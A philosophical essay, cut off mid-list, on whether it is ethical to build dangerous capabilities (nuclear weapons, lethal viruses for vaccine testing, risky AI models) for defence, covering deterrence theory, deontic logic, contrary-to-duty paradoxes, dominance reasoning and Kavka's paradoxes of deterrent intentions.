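# The ethics of developing dangerous capabilities in order to defend against them

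## The problem and the distinctions it needs

A dangerous capability is a weapon, organism, technique or AI system that could cause grave harm if someone used it, stole it, released it or lost control of it. Governments, laboratories and companies sometimes build them for defence because they believe that an attack, an epidemic or a reckless competitor is coming, and that the only protection likely to work requires having the dangerous capability themselves. Anyone responsible for the safety of others ought to prevent grave harm if they can, but it also seems wrong to create something that could kill great numbers of innocent people. The ethical problem is that a defender with no other effective means must act against one of these two ordinary moral beliefs.

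South Korea is a current example. It has no nuclear weapons, while North Korea passed a law in 2022 that allows it to use its own pre-emptively under certain conditions. In a July 2026 survey, 69.1 percent of South Koreans favoured having nuclear weapons if the North's threat persists, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026).

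Suppose a laboratory expects a lethal virus to appear, either naturally or as a weapon, and wants a vaccine ready. To test the vaccine, the laboratory would have to make the virus and expose vaccinated animals to it. For a while, it might hold the only sample of the virus in the world.

Or suppose a company thinks powerful AI models could do enormous damage, and that less careful companies will train them whatever it does. It trains one itself, even though its own model could also do such damage, because it hopes to learn how to make these systems safe and to have some influence over the rest of the industry.

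### Five acts

A defender can do at least five things with a dangerous capability: learn how to make it, make it, keep it, threaten someone with it, and use it. People often lump these together as "having" a weapon, but each can happen without the next. A state can learn how to make a weapon without making one. For example, a Council on Foreign Relations report, summarised by the Miami Herald (2026), describes Japan and South Korea as increasingly interested in "nuclear latency", the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons if needed. The vaccine laboratory could make its virus without keeping it for long, by running the test and destroying the stock the same week. A state can also threaten to use a weapon it has no intention of using.

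The South Korean public seems to draw at least one of these distinctions. In a Gallup Korea poll from August 2026, 55 percent of respondents did not believe that North Korea posed a real risk of starting a war, and 58 percent of that group still wanted South Korea to have its own bomb. According to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026), Gallup interprets this to mean that many people may see the weapon as a deterrent rather than something to fire.

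The distinction between knowing how to make a weapon and having one is sharper for some technologies than for others. Someone who knows how a nuclear bomb works still needs the plutonium to build one, whereas working out in full detail how to break into a program more or less produces the tool for doing it.

A ban on using a weapon need not settle the other four questions, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 shows. The Protocol prohibits using poison gas and bacteriological methods in war, but Zanders (2026) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it does not prohibit developing, producing or stockpiling them. It also works like a contract between its parties, so a state that suffers a gas attack may answer with gas. Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they joined, which, according to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, in effect turned the treaty into an agreement not to use such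 weapons first. A government could therefore stockpile poison gas and announce that it would retaliate with it, without breaking the Protocol.

In 1920 Britain asked the League of Nations' military advisers about poison gas, and they answered that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The advisers' president wanted the study of gases to continue so that states could protect themselves against illegal use. States did not forbid making and keeping biological and chemical weapons until two further treaties, in 1972 for biological weapons and in 1993 for chemical ones.

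The 1925 Geneva Protocol shows that a ban on using a weapon is consistent with permission to make it. It doesn't prove that this is the right place to draw the line, since a treaty records what governments would accept. Anyone who thinks a ban on use should also rule out production needs a further argument.

Limits on possessing a weapon also do not necessarily prohibit its use. In its advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice held that treaties limiting the making, possession and testing of nuclear weapons do not in themselves prohibit their use. The Court did link threat to use, holding that if a given use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, covers these activities explicitly. UNODA's *Treaty overview* lists separate undertakings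 not to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use the weapons, but none that covers merely knowing how to make them.

### Deterrence by threat and defence by denial

A dangerous capability can protect people in two ways. Deterrence by threat prevents an attack by making the attacker expect harm in return. Britain and France rely on it. The Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under North* (2026) says that any adversary threatening either country's vital interests should know it would face the combined strength of both nuclear forces. Defence by denial prevents harm by making the attack fail, as a vaccine or a software patch does. Strategists have paired the two ideas since at least Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), which tried to combine them in a single theory.

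Schaub (2009) explains the difference between denial and punishment in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. An adversary compares the expected value of attacking with that of holding back. Denial lowers the benefits of attacking, and a threat of punishment raises the losses. In an invented example, victory is worth 100 to the attacker, its chance of winning is one half, and it loses 10 by attacking whatever the outcome. Attacking is then worth 40, and holding back is worth nothing. If the defender threatens a retaliation that would make the attacker lose 200, and the attacker sees a one-in-two chance that the threat is real, the value of attacking falls to minus 60. If the defender instead builds defences that cut the chance of victory to one in twenty, the value falls to minus 5. Both values are below zero, so either method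 deters the attack.

The defender's willingness to hurt people affects a potential attacker's calculation when the deterrent is a threat of retaliation, but not when it is a vaccine. The two also differ if the attacker strikes anyway. The threat has then failed, and the defender must decide whether to carry out a retaliation that can no longer prevent the attack, whereas the vaccine still protects people.

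A capability for denial therefore need not involve any intention to harm. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to securing a car with a camera or an anti-theft device, which makes a thief more likely to fail without requiring the owner to have any plans for the thief. Military denial, however, usually means killing invaders. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) argues that the defender needs enough lethal force near the likely site of attack to inflict substantial pain there. The article *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* adds that denial overlaps with punishment and takes many forms. Denial can also require making something dangerous even when the end product is harmless, as when the laboratory had to make the virus to test the vaccine.

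### Consequences, constraints and duties that can lose

Whether the laboratory may do so depends partly on what makes acts right or wrong, and moral philosophers divide into two broad camps on that question. Consequentialists judge a choice by what it brings about, so they hold that none of the five acts is wrong in itself. In their view, making the virus is right if the expected outcome is better than that of not making it. This may be very hard to determine, but the difficulty is factual, because nobody knows the probabilities.

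Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong even when their results would be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) retells the stock example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy person and sharing out the organs. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it. A moral ban that holds even when breaking it would have somewhat better results is called a constraint. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, add that constraints do not derive from special relationships such as parenthood, so the surgeon owes this restraint even to strangers.

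Under a constraint, an agent must not do a forbidden act even if doing it once would stop other people from doing it many times. Critics find this paradoxical, because if such acts are so bad, fewer of them should be better. They also find it somewhat self-regarding, as though avoiding wrongdoing oneself mattered more than the victims. Supporters of constraints reply that wrongs are done to particular people and do not simply add up across them. A company that builds a dangerous AI model to keep worse ones from dominating is making exactly the trade that a constraint would forbid.

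The familiar moral constraints forbid killing and torture, but it isn't obvious that there is a constraint against *making* things. A ban on making needs some basis, perhaps the wrongness of the eventual use, the maker's intentions, or the danger to people nearby. Some deontologists also hold that a person who merely enables another's killing has not killed. If a thief released a laboratory's virus, that distinction would matter a good deal in judging the laboratory.

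Absolutists say that constraints hold whatever the consequences. Threshold deontologists say that they hold until the consequences of obeying them become dire enough, after which consequences decide. On the threshold view, one may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but might be permitted to do it to save a thousand. The difficulty is explaining why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. There was a similar uncertainty in the International Court's opinion. The judges split seven to seven, and by the president's casting vote the court held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but declined to say whether that remained true when a state's survival was at stake.

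The threshold view is hard to apply to dangerous capabilities. The harms that defenders want to prevent are often large enough to cross any plausible threshold, which seems to favour building the capability. But the capability could cause a harm of the same size, so defenders can't decide whether to build it from the size of the stakes alone.

Another way to ease the conflict is to treat both duties as pro tanto, meaning that each has real weight but can be outweighed. Someone who breaks a lunch appointment to help at a road accident has acted rightly but still owes the friend an apology. If a government's duty to protect its citizens and its duty not to make terrible weapons are both of this kind, they don't contradict each other, and the government has to weigh them. A state that built the weapon under such pressure might still owe something to the people it endangers, such as strict safeguards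 or serious efforts to disarm. The risk, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that if good results can outweigh any duty, deontology starts to collapse into consequentialism.

### Intending and foreseeing

Many deontologists care about the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. People intend a harm when they aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. They merely foresee it when they expect it as a side effect. The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians so that their deaths will break the enemy's will, while the other bombs a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die. According to the doctrine of double effect, the second pilot may be acting permissibly, but the first is not. The doctrine is an old principle of Catholic moral theology, and many secular philosophers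 have adopted some form of it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a harmful side effect is permissible only if the good at stake is proportionate to the harm, and on plausible versions of the doctrine the agent must also try to keep the harm small. A common misreading is that the doctrine permits any harm that is a side effect. It does not permit a doctor to treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor foresees the death without intending it.

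It is also not always clear which harms are intended. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, considers armies that fire small nuclear weapons on a European battlefield and predictably kill the civilians who live around it. One view is that killing these civilians is part of the armies' aim in choosing such a weapon. The opposing view tests for intention by asking whether the armies would have achieved their aims any less well if no civilians had been there. They would not, so on this view the deaths were not intended. McMahan observes that no test for intention is generally accepted.

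The distinction still helps to separate the cases at hand. When a state deters its enemy by threatening cities, the threat works because of the prospect of dead civilians, so it is hard to describe that prospect as a side effect of the policy. The vaccine laboratory's staff foresee a chance of a leak, but a leak would serve none of their purposes, and they would spend money to make it less likely. If their work is wrong, it is wrong because it puts other people at risk, not because they are aiming at anyone's death.

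### The nuclear origins of the debate

Philosophers came to these questions through nuclear weapons. In the 1960s Catholic writers, including Elizabeth Anscombe, argued about whether nuclear war could ever respect the rule against intentionally killing the innocent. Strategists such as Thomas Schelling had meanwhile noticed that deterrence produces practical paradoxes, since a deterrer can benefit from being irrational or having fewer options. In a 1978 article, Gregory Kavka turned to the moral paradoxes and asked whether a nuclear power could be right to intend a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. The article became the opening chapter of Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*.

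In 1985 McMahan called one objection to nuclear deterrence the most familiar and probably the most widely accepted. According to this objection, it would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways deterrence depends on, it is wrong to intend a wrong act even conditionally, and credible deterrence requires such an intention. McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but thought this was a poor argument against it. The argument condemns keeping the weapons only because doing so involves an intention to use them. It therefore doesn't apply to a laboratory that threatens nobody, or to a company that hopes its AI model will never hurt anyone, and an objection to what they do needs a different basis.

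## How a duty to deter and a ban on building conflict in logic

The duty to protect people and the ban on making terrible weapons can conflict even when nobody intends to use the weapon. Suppose a government ought to deter an attack, can deter it only by building a nuclear weapon, and ought not to build one. Each claim is believable on its own. One can use deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, to work out exactly which further assumptions make them contradict each other.

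### Two ways to derive a contradiction

Let D stand for "the government deters" and B for "the government builds the weapon". The symbols ¬, & and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then". O means "it ought to be that", so O(D) is the duty to deter and O(¬B) is the ban on building. The box □ means "necessarily". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* reads it as physical necessity, so □(D → B) means that, the world being as it is, the government cannot deter without building.

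A duty to build and a duty not to build do not by themselves contradict each other, because the negation of a duty to build is only the absence of that duty, which is weaker than a duty not to build. Deriving a contradiction from a duty to deter and a ban on building requires two principles about duties. Under the rule on necessary means, anyone who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it requires. Under the no-conflict axiom, the same act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden.

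| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(D) | The duty to deter |
| 2 | □(D → B) | Deterring requires building |
| 3 | O(¬B) | The ban on building |
| 4 | □(D → B) → (O(D) → O(B)) | Rule on necessary means |
| 5 | O(B) | From lines 1, 2 and 4 |
| 6 | O(B) → ¬O(¬B) | No-conflict axiom |
| 7 | ¬O(¬B) | From lines 5 and 6; contradicts line 3 |

The rule on necessary means also works in the other direction. If a government can deter only by building the weapon, then it must give up deterring in order not to build, so the rule turns the ban on building into a ban on deterring. Using the rule to argue that the government must build the weapon therefore doesn't show that the duty to deter is stronger than the ban.

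Both principles follow from a simple picture of duty in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*. A possible world is acceptable if it is as things ought to be. An act is a duty if it happens in every acceptable world, and there is always at least one such world. If the government deters in every acceptable world, and it never deters without building, then it builds in every acceptable world, so building is also a duty. It can't both build and not build in the same world, so building can't be both required and forbidden. The logician Stig Kanger, who had a similar system, stated the assumption that an acceptable world exists as an axiom that it is possible to meet all normative demands. A government that can deter only by building might reasonably doubt that axiom.

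Another derivation replaces both principles with two others. According to the joining rule, which philosophers call agglomeration, someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. According to "ought implies can", nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Let C mean "the government can".

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(D) | The duty to deter |
| 2 | □(D → B) | Deterring requires building |
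| 3 | O(¬B) | The ban on building |
| 4 | O(D & ¬B) | Joining rule, from lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | O(D & ¬B) → C(D & ¬B) | "Ought implies can" |
| 6 | C(D & ¬B) | From lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | ¬C(D & ¬B) | From line 2; contradicts line 6 |

Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, distinguish ten versions of "ought implies can". One of the weakest requires only that a person's duties be logically consistent, and its formula is the no-conflict axiom. That version is too weak for this derivation, because deterring an enemy without a bomb is logically possible. The derivation needs at least the stronger version, which requires that a duty be something that could actually come about now.

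On another version, whatever is a duty *ought* to be possible. A government that accepted only this version would face no contradiction, but it would have an additional duty to make it possible to deter without building, perhaps by finding an ally or improving its conventional defences.

### Escaping the contradiction

The easiest way to avoid the conflict is to deny that deterring requires building. Nobody then has to give up a moral belief, and the dispute becomes one about the evidence on weapons and enemies. The claim that deterring requires building is also a strong one. Defenders often believe that a dangerous capability is the protection most *likely* to work, which doesn't imply that it is the only one that could. If building merely improves the odds of deterring an attack, line 2 is false and neither derivation works. The defender then has to compare probabilities.

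If deterrence really does require building the capability, one can avoid the conflict by denying the duty to deter. The philosopher Alan Donagan held that moral rules are absolute but have tacit conditions. On such a view, a government might have a duty to protect its citizens *by permissible means*, much as a lawyer's duty to defend a client does not extend to bribing the judge. When only forbidden means would work, the duty does not apply. Citizens then lose their claim to protection in some of the cases where they need it most.

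Another option is to treat the ban on building as pro tanto, so that a weightier duty can override it. The no-conflict axiom then applies only to what the government ought to do all things considered, so there is no contradiction.

Such a ban cannot settle the conflict until someone weighs it against the duty to deter. W. D. Ross, who held that every moral rule can give way in some circumstances, also thought it implausible to rank the rules in a fixed order. Preventing a serious injury matters more than keeping a promise, but keeping an important promise can matter more than preventing a slight injury. Protecting citizens is part of a government's role, while the ban on making terrible weapons applies to everyone, but this difference doesn't resolve the conflict either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausible that either general duties or the duties of a particular role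 always take priority.

Ranking the two duties would not resolve the conflict if both came from the same rule. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. The same duty to save her child supports either choice. A defender may face a similar conflict, since the reason to deter the attack and the reason not to build the weapon could both be that innocent people should not be killed.

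Philosophers who deny that there are real dilemmas usually say that Sophie ought to save one child or the other, just as someone who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers ought to save one of them. This answer is less satisfying when every option is forbidden than when every option is a duty. It would imply that a government ought either to build a weapon that could destroy a city or to leave its own cities defenceless, whichever it likes, which is a strange moral conclusion. The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that no benefit could make up for violating them. If the ban on building is one of these, the government cannot weigh it against anything.

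### Ross's paradox

One might instead reject the rule on necessary means, which has some odd consequences. The best known comes from the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross). Suppose you ought to post a letter. If you post it, then it is true that you post it or burn it, so by the rule you ought to post it or burn it. This sounds as though you could do your duty by burning the letter.

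The usual defence of the rule is that its conclusion about Ross's letter is odd but harmless, because someone who burns the letter still breaks the duty to post it. The letter case also differs from deterrence. "Posting or burning" is a logical consequence of posting, not a means of doing it, whereas the government must build the weapon in order to deter. Someone could reject the general rule because of Ross's letter but keep a narrower rule about means, and the contradiction would return.

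Avoiding the conflict requires rejecting the narrower rule too. The government would then have a duty to deter but no duty to build the weapon it needs to do so. It's hard to see how ministers could act on that. Rejecting the rule also leaves intact the other derivation, which relies on joining duties together. So although Ross's paradox is a good reason to be careful with the rule, it gives little reason to think that a duty to deter is compatible with a ban on building.

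### Whether real moral dilemmas exist

Some philosophers accept the conflict as a genuine moral dilemma, in which an agent ought to do each of two things, cannot do both, and neither duty overrides the other. Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross assumed that a good moral theory would rule dilemmas out. Other philosophers have challenged that assumption over roughly the last sixty years, and they have had to choose which principle to drop. E. J. Lemmon gave up "ought implies can", while Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen gave up the joining rule.

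Either move blocks the derivation that joins the duties, but not the one that uses the rule on necessary means. To block that one, believers in dilemmas commonly reject the rule. Few of them want to give up the no-conflict axiom. Lemmon remarked that a deontic logic without that axiom would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

Giving up the joining rule entirely also seems excessive. If a laboratory ought to lock its freezer and ought to record who opens it, it surely ought to do both. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen defends Williams's account of moral conflict but thinks its rejection of the rule is too crude, and proposes joining duties only where "ought implies can" allows. The laboratory's two duties would then join, but the government's would not, because it cannot fulfil both.

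Ruth Marcus argued that principles can lead to a dilemma and still be consistent, as long as there is some possible world in which people could always obey all of them. "Deter attacks" and "never build nuclear weapons" pass this test, since a government with weaker enemies could obey both. But this is of little use to a government facing the dilemma. Similarly, a defence lawyer's duties to keep clients' secrets and to tell the court when they commit perjury are consistent, because there is a possible world where clients don't lie, but knowing this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has lied.

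Williams and Marcus also argued that moral dilemmas exist by pointing to moral residue, the guilt or remorse that remains after a hard choice. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to fight, but he was his mother's only consolation. He will feel guilty whether he leaves her or stays and doesn't fight. If guilt would be appropriate either way, and guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, then the student does wrong whatever he chooses. One could say the same of ministers who must either build a weapon and endanger foreign civilians or refuse and see their own citizens killed.

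The weak point is the claim that the student should feel guilt rather than regret. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will feel terrible about the pain, and ought to, but has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the student should feel guilt assumes that he has done wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. It's also doubtful that making amends always implies wrongdoing. A coach who rightly picks one player over another may still owe the disappointed one some encouragement. Moral residue therefore fits the view that there are dilemmas about as well as it fits the opposing view.

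Accepting that a government faces a dilemma, in which building and not building are both wrong, leaves it without guidance on a decision it still has to make. Aquinas and Donagan allowed for dilemmas that people bring on themselves, for example by making two promises they know to be incompatible. A government would be in this position if it promised by treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons and then promised an ally protection that only its own nuclear weapons could provide. The dilemma would result from the government's mistake in making those promises rather than from a flaw in the moral theory.

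The two duties can also belong to different people. A defence minister might have a duty to provide a deterrent, and a physicist a duty not to build one. They can't both fulfil their duties, but neither has contradictory duties, and the derivations apply only when a single agent has both. Talking about what "the state" ought to do can hide the fact that the duties belong to different people.

### Do not build, but if you build, guard it

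The remaining way to avoid the conflict is to make the duties conditional on what others do. If a government ought to build when its enemy builds, and ought not to otherwise, the two duties never apply at the same time. But conditional duties are difficult to express in logic, especially those that apply after someone has already done something wrong, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes how sets of ordinary sentences that seem consistent become inconsistent when translated into standard deontic logic.

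Roderick Chisholm published the original puzzle in 1963, using a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. It works just as well with a weapon:

1. The government ought not to build the weapon.
2. It ought to be that if the government does not build the weapon, it does not hire guards for one.
3. If the government builds the weapon, it ought to hire guards.
4. The government builds the weapon.

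These sentences are reasonable. A government with no weapon shouldn't spend money on guarding one, and a government that has wrongly built one should at least keep it away from thieves. But let G stand for hiring guards, and write the sentences in the obvious way, as O(¬B), O(¬B → ¬G), B → O(G) and B. Sentences 1 and 2 imply that the government ought not to hire guards, while sentences 3 and 4 imply that it ought to. The no-conflict axiom rules out having both obligations, so the four sentences contradict each other.

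Rewriting sentence 3 as O(B → G), the same form as sentence 2, removes the contradiction but makes sentence 3 redundant. If the government doesn't build, "if it builds, it hires guards" is automatically true, so the new version follows from the ban on building alone. But the ban also implies "it ought to be that if the government builds the weapon, it leaves it unguarded". If we instead rewrite sentence 2 to match the original form of sentence 3, sentence 2 becomes redundant, because it then follows from the fact that the government has built the weapon.

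Most logicians have concluded that conditional duties need their own notation. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) uses one that ignores every future where the condition fails, then defines the duty as whatever the best available actions have in common. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car ought to stay behind a slower car rather than risk a head-on collision by overtaking, but if it does pull out, it ought to get back into its lane. In the weapon case, the best futures contain no weapon, the next best contain a guarded one, and the worst contain an unguarded one, so the ban on building a weapon is consistent with the duty to guard one that has been built.

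A further mistake is possible even with the better notation. Suppose the government has built the weapon, and one concludes that it ought unconditionally to have a guarded weapon. Having a guarded weapon requires having a weapon, so by the rule on necessary means, the government ought to have a weapon. A duty meant to limit the damage now requires doing it. *Arguing from Facts to Duties and Conversely* (2002) calls this the paradox of lesser evil and attributes it to the same kind of rule that produced Ross's paradox. In James Forrester's 1984 version, if Doe is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently, but it should not follow that he ought to kill her.

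Anyone who argues from "if we build this, we should build it carefully" to "we should build this" is making the same mistake. The conditional duty only gives them a reason to be careful if they build. Duties that depend on what other people will do are different, because a rival's behaviour may be out of one's control. Such a duty can be expressed in logic, but whether someone else's predicted wrongdoing changes what one may do is a moral question.

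### The dominance argument for disarmament

One argument for disarming seems to settle the matter with no need to weigh duties. Suppose a country must either keep its nuclear weapons or give them up, and there will either be a war or not. The table gives invented losses for each outcome, with higher numbers being worse.

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Armed | 101 | 1 |
| Disarmed | 50 | 0 |

One argument for nuclear disarmament is that a country is better off without nuclear weapons whether or not there is a war. If there is a war, a nuclear one is worse than a conventional one, and if there is peace, the weapons are expensive. The argument relies on the Dominance Principle, which Titelbaum states in *Decision Theory*: if an act has a better outcome than another in every possible state of the world, one should prefer it. Titelbaum also warns that following this principle sometimes leads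 to very bad decisions.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, used the disarmament argument as an example in *The Logic of Decision*. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes his diagnosis that the reasoning is sound only with the extra premise that the probabilities of war and peace are the same whichever option the country chooses. But the purpose of deterrence is to change those probabilities.

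Suppose the chance of war is 2 percent if the country is armed and 20 percent if it is disarmed. Its expected loss is then 0.02 × 101 + 0.98 × 1 = 3 if armed and 0.20 × 50 + 0.80 × 0 = 10 if disarmed. Arming is the much better choice, even though disarming has the lower loss in each column of the table.

Other invented numbers reverse the result. If the chance of war when disarmed is only 5 percent, the expected loss from disarming falls to 2.5, and disarming is the better option. With these losses and a 2 percent risk of war when armed, the two options are equal if the risk when disarmed is 6 percent. Jeffrey also saw that a supporter of disarmament could accept that deterrence prevents deliberate wars but argue that it makes accidental ones more likely. If accidents raised the armed country's total risk of war from 2 to 10 percent, its expected loss would be 11, against 10 for a disarmed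 country with a 20 percent risk. These examples show only that the answer depends on probabilities the dominance argument leaves out.

The argument is tempting because both of its steps sound right. Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, discusses a smoker who reasons the same way: if I'm going to get cancer, I may as well enjoy smoking, and if I'm not, I may as well enjoy smoking, so I should smoke. Charlow thinks that each conditional has a true reading, and that the mistake is detaching the conclusion when the act affects which condition comes about. Michael Dummett gives a wartime version, in which a man in Britain decides during an air raid that precautions are pointless because he will either be killed anyway or survive anyway.

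Arguments for arming can have the same flaw as arguments for disarmament. "Whether or not our rival arms, we are better off armed" has the same form, and it fails in the same way if arming makes the rival more likely to arm.

Dominance has nevertheless been important in deontic logic. John Horty, who wrote on it with Richmond Thomason in *Nondeterministic Action and Dominance* (1996), later built a theory of duty around it. As Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain it, an agent ought to bring about whatever all undominated actions guarantee. One action dominates another only if it is better against every combination of independent choices that other agents might make. An enemy who waits to see whether a country is armed is not choosing independently, so "war" and "peace" can't serve as the columns of the table. Both war and peace remain possible under each policy. Being disarmed and at war is worse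 than being armed and at peace, so disarming does not dominate arming, and arming does not dominate disarming either. Horty's theory therefore yields no duty to arm or to disarm.

Dominance can also mislead people who lack information. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, discuss Horty's puzzle about a hidden coin. A correct bet on the coin pays 10 euros, a wrong bet pays nothing, and declining to bet pays 5. Whichever side is up, the best action is to bet on that side. Horty's original theory therefore implies that the agent knows it ought to bet, although taking the 5 euros is reasonable. A government that can't tell whether its enemy is aggressive or frightened might be in a similar position. A cautious middle course could be sensible even if it isn't the best response to either kind of enemy.

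The later paper *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) bases one kind of duty on which actions maximise expected value given the agent's beliefs. In this sense, an anaesthetist who gives a fatal drug because of a mistake in the patient's chart does what she ought to do. Two governments with the same values could have opposite duties because they disagreed about the chance of war. A government that armed because of false intelligence it had good reason to believe would have some excuse.

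A good argument for disarmament therefore has to compare probabilities, as McMahan (1986) does. McMahan argues that one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it also makes a much less bad outcome more likely. The increase in probability must not be significantly greater than the decrease, and no other bad effects can be large enough to cancel the benefit. McMahan concludes that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally and rely on non-nuclear defence. The conclusion depends heavily on the estimates. With a 2 percent chance of nuclear war when armed and a 20 percent chance of a lesser war when disarmed, McMahan's principle would not support disarming. Logic alone cannot settle this choice, which Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb* similarly describes as one between a small chance of the worse disaster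 and a larger chance of the milder one.

### What logic leaves open

Three claims cannot all be true if duties extend to necessary means and never conflict: a government has a duty to deter, it is under a strict ban on building the weapon, and it cannot deter without building it. They also cannot all be true if two duties always combine into a duty to do both and "ought" implies "can". Keeping all three claims therefore means giving up at least one principle from each pair. The derivations do not show which claim to drop. Someone can accept every step and conclude either that there was no duty to deter or that the ban has exceptions, depending on whether they are surer of the ban or the duty. Kavka's puzzle about intending a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out has the same structure. Choosing between the claims takes a moral argument about what is wrong with building the weapon,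 and how wrong it is.

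## Whether it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do

A common objection to nuclear deterrence is that it requires an intention to do wrong. This objection assumes that such an intention is always wrong. Kavka doubted this, and used an imaginary country to explain why.

### Kavka's special deterrent situation

Nation N faces a nuclear-armed rival superpower. It believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will reliably prevent an attack, and that the threat will work only if N means it, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. But N knows that if the rival destroyed it anyway, retaliating would be wrong. It would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating what was left of the world, but it would also kill many millions of people who had no part in the attack.

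Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. This intention would very likely prevent the offence.
3. The harms involved are very large, and weighing them by their probabilities strongly favours having the intention.
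4. If the offence happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the intention.

The last two conditions can both hold, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people in N, and retaliation would kill another 100 million in the rival country. The chance of an attack is 1 percent if N intends to retaliate and 10 percent if it doesn't. The expected number of deaths is then 2 million with the intention and 10 million without it. But once an attack has happened, retaliating adds 100 million deaths and saves nobody.

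Kavka thought such situations would be rare, because bluffing usually has a reasonable chance of working. But writers on nuclear strategy often claimed that deterrence requires a real intention to retaliate. If they were right, the Cold War superpowers may have been in such a situation.

To get a moral conclusion from the case, Kavka adds the premise that when the stakes are enormous, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences, even if other moral considerations count against it. He restricts this premise in three ways. It applies only to preventing great harm, not to gaining great benefits. People must be likely to suffer serious injustice if the agent fails to act. And the act must carry at most a small risk that the agent will do something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent.

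The restriction about risk is meant to make the premise acceptable to absolutists. Someone who thinks killing the innocent is always wrong can still accept a small chance of ending up doing it. But an absolutist who thinks it is also always wrong to *intend* such killing will reject the premise, as some of Kavka's critics do.

### Three paradoxes

The Wrongful Intentions Principle holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows would be wrong. Kavka found it so widely accepted that philosophers rarely argued for it. We think no better of a would-be murderer whose victim dies of a heart attack just before the attempt. The principle also seems to apply to conditional intentions. Someone who resolves to kill a neighbour if the neighbour insults them again is a bad person, even if no insult follows.

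If Kavka's premise is true, Nation N is a counterexample, because N is right to form the intention to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong. An intention normally matters because of the act it leads to, but N's intention has what Kavka calls autonomous effects, which don't depend on anyone carrying it out. It changes what the enemy does, and if it works, it prevents the circumstances in which N would retaliate. So N's leaders can want to have the intention without wanting to kill anyone.

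A further paradox is that a good leader may be unable to intend to retaliate. A morally good person treats conclusive moral reasons as conclusive, and a rational person doesn't intend to do what they believe they have conclusive reasons not to do. Resolutely saying "I will retaliate" doesn't change that. A vengeful leader would not have this difficulty. Kavka points out that this contradicts the Right-Good Principle, which holds that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in that situation.

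Good leaders might then try to turn themselves into people who can form the intention, perhaps through re-education that makes them care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka concludes that it would be right to try, because so much is at stake. His conclusion contradicts the Virtue Preservation Principle, that it is wrong to deliberately make oneself less virtuous. His conclusion also implies that a leader who is already vengeful enough to deter the enemy would do wrong by reforming.

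The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, because someone who is justified in doing something keeps their integrity by doing it. Kavka answers that it could be right to start corrupting oneself even though one becomes a worse person by the end. He imagines three leaders. One refuses to be corrupted and lets the disaster happen, another succeeds in corrupting herself, and the third sincerely tries but fails because his good character is too strong. Kavka suspects that we admire the third leader most.

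Self-corruption carries an unusual risk, that of later doing wrong on purpose. A leader who becomes vengeful, like a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang, risks later killing people on purpose, whereas a driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger risks killing someone by accident.

### Three claims that conflict

The puzzle about intentions comes down to three claims, which cannot all be true of N:

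1. Retaliating after an attack would be wrong.
2. Forming the intention to retaliate is permissible, because it is the only reliable way to prevent the attack.
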